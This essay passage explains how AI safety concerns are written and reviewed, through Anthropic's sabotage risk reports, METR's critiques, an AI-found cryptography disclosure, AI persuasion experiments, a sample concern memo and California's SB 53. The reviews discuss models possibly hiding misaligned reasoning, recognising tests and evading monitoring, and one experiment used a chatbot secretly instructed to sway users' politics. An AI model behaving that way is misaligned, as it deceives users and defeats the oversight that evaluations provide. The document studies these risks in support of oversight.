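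Anthropic was "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. It did not think these general points were enough, so it also examined nine specific ways sabotage could happen, from leaking a company's secrets to influencing decisions in a major government.

Bowman and colleagues called the document a "risk report" because "safety case" might imply that Anthropic had met a target set in advance, and they wanted to describe the existing level of risk. Haddon-Cave had proposed "risk case" after the Nimrod accident for a similar reason. The new name didn't remove Anthropic's incentive to reach a reassuring conclusion about its own product, however. Anthropic asked METR to review the draft, along with an internal team whose job is to challenge the company's safety arguments.

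### Agreeing with the answer but not the argument

The external review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), separately rates the evidence and the reasoning for each major claim and marks whether METR agrees with it. It also grades each objection as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the main conclusion, and a critical issue probably would. An earlier draft had 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic revised its report, and the published review lists 9 minor issues, 3 significant ones and no critical ones.

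One minor issue was that Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that a model can be easy to trick and still be capable. Another minor issue concerned trials in which auditors had to find flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The auditors succeeded, but METR thought the flaws were so common and so easy to trigger that finding them was little evidence that auditors could find subtler ones.

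METR's most important objection was to Anthropic's reliance on what the model wrote. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic argued that a model with a hidden motive would probably reveal it there or in its behaviour. METR thought the model might have learned not to write such reasoning down, and might recognise a test without mentioning it. The tester in the earlier examples has the same doubt. If METR was right, a good result on Anthropic's tests for dangerous goals (its alignment assessment) was less reassuring than the company believed.

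METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion. An example with invented figures shows how it could do both. Suppose an assessor starts with a 5% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and the model then passes the assessment. If the assessment would catch 80% of models with such goals and never flags a harmless one, the chance falls to about 1%. If it would catch only 20%, the chance falls to about 4%. If there is also a 1% chance that the model is capable of causing a catastrophe without being stopped, the combined risk is about 0.01% in the first case and 0.04% in the second. Someone with less confidence in the assessment could therefore estimate four times as much risk and still call the total very low.

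If the model becomes so capable that the 1% rises to 50%, the combined risks become about 0.5% and 2%, and the same flaw in the assessment would matter a great deal.

METR also uncovered a mistake through its questions. It had sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions. Such a penalty can teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first answered that the amount of this training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A general question such as "Is the model's reasoning trustworthy?" would probably not have uncovered the mistake.

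### The reviews of February's reports

Anthropic published a report on sabotage and a broader risk report in February 2026, both covering a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6.

In March, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main concern was again that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. This time it also had examples of mildly misaligned behaviour that the alignment assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. It recommended that Anthropic investigate more deeply whether the model recognises tests and whether it disguises misaligned reasoning.

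METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A few such weeks are very weak evidence against a rare catastrophe, for the same reason that safe shuttle flights were. They are better evidence that the tests had not missed any dramatic abilities, because some of the model's many users would probably have noticed them.

METR's review in May was harsher. It covered the section of the broader report on whether AI could automate research and development, in any field, in a way that led to catastrophe. Anthropic rated that risk "very low" too, partly based on a survey about how people used the model. METR found that the survey was too small and poorly framed, and that its answer options were too coarse. It also noted that, in its own earlier research, people had found such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic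 had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

Small samples make it hard to show that something is absent. If 14% of a company's researchers think a model could replace a colleague, a random sample of 20 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. Counting a blank answer as a "no" can also make a sample of that size look unanimous when it wasn't.

Anthropic's argument also had a gap because it concentrated on full automation, and AI could speed up research dangerously before it could do all of it. METR concluded that it would "likely disagree" with the rating based on Anthropic's evidence alone. But it accepted the rating because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR said a better report would need a larger survey with finer answer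 options, as well as measurements that would show progress earlier.

An executive who read only that METR agreed with "very low" would have missed all of this. The most useful sentence in the May review for that executive is the one about what METR would have concluded without the outside evidence. A reviewer who accepts a claim for reasons other than the author's should say so, or the author will take the agreement as support for the original argument.

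For both February reports, METR published a review of the original version and another of the revised one, and advised readers to start with the review of the original. With only the second review, readers could not have seen how good Anthropic's reasoning was before anyone checked it.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report covered three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

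Anthropic acknowledged that the existing evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The change was therefore a judgment about a borderline case, and it does not prove that Anthropic had caught a model planning harm. But there was less reason for reassurance than before. As of 15 July, the date the report covers, Anthropic's most capable model was used only internally, and the company considered it slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. Doubts about a model's goals matter more as the model becomes more capable, as in the invented figures above.

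The report also gave critics information about Anthropic's own practices. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses its passages on training that exposed models' written reasoning to grading, training directly on misaligned behaviour, and a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. METR had found the first of these problems in 2025 by asking for details.

METR's 2025 review used two terms for what seems to be the same judgment, agreeing in its summary that the risk from Opus 4 was "low" and in its detailed findings that it was "very low". The difference hardly mattered while Anthropic's rating stayed the same. Once the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low", readers needed to know whether the estimate had grown by a tenth or by a factor of ten, and what result would change it again. Most decision makers would have found an explanation in the form "we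 thought X in February, we think Y now, and Z is why" more useful than either term.

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was "low", but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to give the models good values. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

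That last doubt is more serious than a disagreement about the rating, because readers learn nothing from an assessment that would give a "low" rating whether the risk was low or high. METR's agreement also depends on what the models cannot yet do, so anyone who relies on it to approve a later model would have to check that the later model still cannot do those things.

### What the redactions hid

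Readers of the public reports saw less than METR did. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic removed details of how it filtered training data and trained its models, how the models differed from one another, and how far some internal research had progressed. It marked each redaction in the text and said it made them to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets. METR checked the redactions against the full version and thought they struck a reasonable balance.

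The only redactions that mattered to METR's judgment covered Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Anthropic used these estimates as part of its argument that Opus 4 could not be dramatically more capable. METR agreed that the figures should stay private but asked Anthropic to tell readers that they existed and what they were for, which Anthropic did. METR could not verify the estimates directly.

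METR's reviewers also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic read the review before publication. METR states that this did not change its conclusions or tone. It could not publish Anthropic's answers to its list of assumptions. It had planned to check those answers by interviewing several employees privately, but had completed only one interview by publication, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. Outside readers therefore have to trust METR, which had to trust Anthropic on several points.

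METR (2026) received a version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report with five passages that the public did not see. For its pilot assessment of four companies that spring, METR said in one sentence that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. A statement like this places almost no burden on a company and lets readers know whether they are missing something important.

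By October 2026, METR had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the August report. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too reassured, and would not have known this without METR's review.

### A firm finding with the details withheld

A developer can also be sure of a danger but unable to describe it openly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported better attacks on two cryptographic methods, mathematical techniques for keeping data private or proving who sent it. The methods were HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. The researchers could name them and be open about the attacks because no system in use was affected.

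On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had separately found weaknesses in this cryptography while testing unreleased models. The statement is only a few paragraphs long and has noticeable gaps in its coverage of the five parts of a concern.

| Part | What the companies disclosed | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
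| Observation | Mathematical weaknesses in some cryptography now in use | Which methods, and how the companies found the weaknesses |
| Harm | A threat to some of the protection the internet relies on | What an attacker could read or forge |
| Likelihood | No immediate threat to the public | How long that will remain true |
| Confidence | Two companies made such findings separately | The evidence, and whether they found the same weaknesses |
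| Request | Follow the US government's steps for moving to newer methods | A deadline for everyone else |

The newer methods are post-quantum cryptography, which mathematicians designed to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI stated that the weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Stating this limit helps people decide which methods to switch to without showing attackers where to find the weaknesses.

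The companies also promised to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and their critical systems sooner. This is stronger evidence of concern than an adjective, because the move is expensive and has a date. It may also show readers that the companies think the problem needs to be fixed within roughly months, rather than days.

The companies had a good reason to withhold the rest. As they pointed out, American companies are not the only ones doing such research, and naming a weak method would save an attacker much of the search. METR vouched for the parts of the risk reports that the public could not see. In this case, governments had to vouch for what was withheld, and they began three days before the companies spoke.

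### How governments and markets reacted

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect government communications, published two notices. In one (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*), it told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods and called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat". In the other, a joint statement with two other federal bodies, it said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

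The notices don't strictly contradict each other. A danger can be significant without being immediate, and attackers can store encrypted data now to read later. But The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile them. Readers were also still taking in a different warning. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that two days earlier Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards themselves, and that independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical.

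On 3 December, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the discovery was new, valid, and separate from Anthropic's published attack, but would not name the methods (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Experts found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to change over quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

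By then others had supplied the missing details. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed on the findings. On the evening of 2 December he told his followers to assume that the findings affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common families of cryptographic methods. Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves, and its price fell by as much as 14%, from about $59,300 shortly after the posts to about $50,900 the next morning. The cryptocurrency market lost about $200 billion in 24 hours (Torpey (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*).

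Prince's posts were probably not the only cause. Investors were also worried about interest rates, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026), and bitcoin had been falling since September. After the companies' statement on 5 December, bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, The Rupture Brief reports.

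In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) blames secrecy for leaving the public to work from "breadcrumbs". As he understood it, those who knew the facts had sworn to keep them secret. The US agency responsible for civilian standards had published one statement, which gave no technical details and was not linked from its home page. In *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, Sabin (2026) similarly argues that alarming interpretations filled an "information vacuum" and that fewer people may believe the next warning.

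Secrecy explains only part of the reaction, because the official reassurance was public on 2 December, before most of the fall. Readers had to choose between a cautious sentence from three agencies and a vivid one from an executive who had seen the evidence. Without naming any methods, the companies and agencies could have agreed on one short text before they briefed anyone, and asked everyone they briefed to repeat both the warning and its limits.

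The weaknesses were real and two governments had confirmed the warning, so "crying wolf" is also an odd description of it. The exaggeration came mostly from people interpreting the warning, but the public may not remember that. If the tornado studies apply here, the episode will probably lead some people, though not all, to ignore the next warning.

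## What would the concern look like on one page?

Anthropic and OpenAI had found the weaknesses they warned about, but most people who write a safety concern know much less. Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that its chatbot could slowly shift the political views of people who use it every day. This risk is speculative because nobody has shown that it happens in ordinary use, and diffuse because no single conversation would do noticeable harm. Two large experiments from 2026 are relevant, and their results seem at first to conflict.

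### What the experiments found

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. Compared with that group, AI models moved people about 14 points towards the position the models argued for, which was more than any group of human persuaders achieved.

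| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made far more factual claims. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with about 7p for a professional canvasser.

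When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed some participants again, typically after ten months, the effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain it. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models with 19,145 people and found that some models were more persuasive than others, so a company can't assume that its next model will be as persuasive as its last.

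All these participants had agreed to a conversation with someone who was trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to daily use. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built, first for four weeks to get accustomed to it and then for another eight. During those eight weeks, 1,422 of the voters used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and 632 of them were assigned to one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

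Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a later analysis of support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 95% interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on that question could be zero or nearly four points.

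The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Its arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

Timing explains part of the tenfold gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but some covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was about 0.10 standard deviations, still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

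Some features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than it would be in real life. Velez and colleagues paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views. But they gave the model restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade, which a determined company could do. They cancelled a planned follow-up because the first effect was so small, and nobody knows how long that effect lasted.

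The two experiments are compatible. A chatbot can change minds in a conversation about politics, but people rarely have one. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that, in one week in September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude touched on elections or voting, and nearly 6% touched on politics, policy or social issues of any kind. The researcher's worry differs from both experiments because nobody told the chatbot to persuade anyone. An accidental lean would probably be weaker than a deliberate argument, but it could affect replies on many more subjects and continue for years.

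### Two drafts that would fail

A cautious researcher might send this:

> I wanted to share some early thoughts on possible long-term effects of the assistant. Sustained use could, in some circumstances, influence users' attitudes, perhaps including political ones. The literature is mixed and more research is probably needed. I'm happy to discuss this.

A manager can agree with every sentence and do nothing. The researcher does not mention seeing anything in the company's own model and asks for nothing except perhaps a chat.

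A frightened researcher might send this instead:

> Our chatbot is manipulating millions of voters. Studies prove that AI beats world champion debaters and that one conversation moves people by 21 points. The new model is biased. We have to take it down today, before it decides an election.

The 21-point figure is real, but it comes from an open conversation with a chatbot instructed to persuade. The same paper reports 1 point for covert argument. A manager who finds that result will doubt the rest of the message, and one who doesn't check may withdraw a useful product for no good reason. The draft also gives no likelihood, and its first request is the most expensive measure.

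### The finished page

In this version, † marks a figure or date invented for illustration.

> To the head of model behaviour, 7 December 2026†
>
> Request: I would like to borrow one analyst for two weeks† to check whether our new model takes sides on economic policy. I am not asking for a delay.
>
> Observation: I gave our old and new models the same 1,000† everyday questions about money and work. None asked for an opinion. The new model favoured higher public spending in 90† replies and lower spending in 30†. For the old model, the figures were 50† and 40†.
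>
> How it could do harm: The model leans one way, users raise these subjects often enough to be affected, its replies shift their views slightly, and those shifts last and add up. Our own data cover only the first step.
>
> Likelihood: I think there is about a 3%† chance that, within a year, this moves regular users' support for some economic policy by two† points or more. The check would probably lower my estimate to 1%†, but could raise it to 9%†.
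>
> Confidence: My confidence is low because I rated the replies myself and know of no study of a year's use.
>
> Strongest evidence against: Velez and colleagues had a chatbot covertly argue against users' views for eight weeks. It moved those views by about one point, and the true effect may be zero.
>
> Indicator: We will measure the gap between the two kinds of one-sided reply, now six† points, on 1,000† new questions. Raters with different politics will judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them. We will also count how often users raise these subjects.
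>
> Trigger: If the gap exceeds four† points, your team corrects the lean before the January† update. Otherwise I will withdraw this concern.
>
> Owner and review: You own this concern and will review it on 21 December 2026†.

### Which lines rest on evidence?

Putting the request first is a judgment call, because none of the experiments tested whether executives respond better to a request at the top. Dunn's memo about the reactor at Toledo does show what can happen when a request has no owner or date. The concern says that the writer doesn't want a delay because a hurried reader might otherwise think the writer wants one.

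The observation includes the old model because without a comparison, nobody could tell whether 90 one-sided replies were unusual. The Challenger engineers needed the undamaged flights for the same reason. The gap grew from one point to six, and a change that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 such tests. That calculation can't correct for a biased rater, so the page includes a note on who rated the replies and a request for other raters.

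The second and fourth causal steps are the most doubtful. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations with the chatbot that Velez and colleagues built, and everyday money and work topics came up in 4.5%. Their weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect grew over time. The researcher includes the fourth step because the worry depends on it, and a reader who rejects it can say so.

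The 3% is a personal estimate, and so is the choice of two points as the size of shift that matters. If a third of voters used the chatbot and the others were unaffected, a two-point shift among users would be a shift of about 0.7 points among all voters, enough to change only a very close vote. The wording has better support, since experiments on probability phrases suggest that "a 3% chance" directs attention to the danger and "unlikely" directs it away. The range is at least consistent with the 3% estimate, because a three in four chance of ending at 1% and a one in four chance of ending at 9% average to 3%.

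Including the strongest evidence against the concern may make the reader worry less, but the vaccine and hurricane studies suggest it should also make a sceptical reader trust the researcher more. It also stops a critic from citing the paper later as a refutation. The page leaves out the contest with the debaters because those conversations were nothing like the ones that worry the researcher, even though including it would make the danger more vivid.

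The researcher can defend the trigger with arithmetic. If the true gap is six points, a test with 1,000 new questions will show a gap above four points about 96% of the time. If the new model is no more one-sided than the old one, this will happen less than once in 1,000 tests. But nobody knows how large a lean in the replies would shift users' views by two points, so the trigger can detect a lean but not whether it does harm. Correcting a lean should take little enough work to justify acting that early. Choosing the head of model behaviour as the owner is also a judgment, but someone has to be the owner, and this person can order the correction.

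### If a new study changed the numbers

Suppose another team repeats the eight-week experiment with the same number of people. If it finds a covert effect twice as large, 0.068 standard deviations, the two studies average 0.051, with a 95% interval of about 0.026 to 0.076. If it finds no effect, they average 0.017, with an interval of about −0.008 to 0.042. The researcher might then revise the page as follows, again with invented likelihoods.

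| Line | The new study doubles the effect | The new study finds no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest evidence against | Covert argument has about a seventh of the effect of one open conversation | Two studies together cannot tell the effect from zero |
| Likelihood | About 5% | About 2% |
| Request | The same check, and a survey of users' views if the lean is real | Add the 1,000 questions to the next routine test |
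| Review | 21 December, as before | After the next routine test |

A study that found twice the effect from an *open* conversation, 42 points instead of 21, would change the page very little, because the main obstacle was how rarely the subject came up. A year-long study in which the effect grew every month would matter much more, because it would support the weakest step in the argument. The researcher would then have to rewrite the likelihood completely. Neither study would change the observation, because a study of someone else's chatbot can't show whether this one leans.

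### Where to send it

The researcher should first send the page to whoever can grant the request, usually the line manager or the owner named on the page. If that person has a stake in the release or hasn't answered by the review date, the researcher should send it to a safety committee and note who has already seen it. Outside bodies come last for a concern this uncertain, and the researcher should get legal advice before sending them internal data.

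California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, covers such reports. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, but only for these large companies.

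SB 53 also bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, share reports with directors every quarter, and give the person who made the report monthly updates on their response, a rule that would have required someone at Babcock & Wilcox to answer Dunn.

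But the researcher's page would probably not qualify. The law protects warnings about a "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A slow shift in political opinion is not a single incident and damages no property. The law also protects reports that the company has broken SB 53, but SB 53 doesn't require a chatbot to be politically neutral.

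Many employees don't qualify either, because the protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls this definition "quite narrow". According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments to the bill removed contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late changes weakened safeguards critics had sought.

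Other employees can rely on an older state law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects anyone who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, according to Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021), but it doesn't help someone who reports a danger that is legal.

Another gap is that SB 53 does not require public risk summaries for models trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer, although the legislature acknowledged in the bill that less advanced models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future. The law's whistleblower rules do cover a frontier developer's smaller general-purpose models. The state must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions.

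The state also has no systematic way to check that companies comply, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). Enforcement therefore depends partly on tips from staff, whom the law protects only selectively. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks and that California still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. In September 2026 the governor asked state agencies for recommendations on independent verification and wider incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Wider incident reporting would still miss the researcher's concern, because there is no incident to report. Mandatory independent audits might catch it, because auditors could put the same 1,000 questions to every new model.
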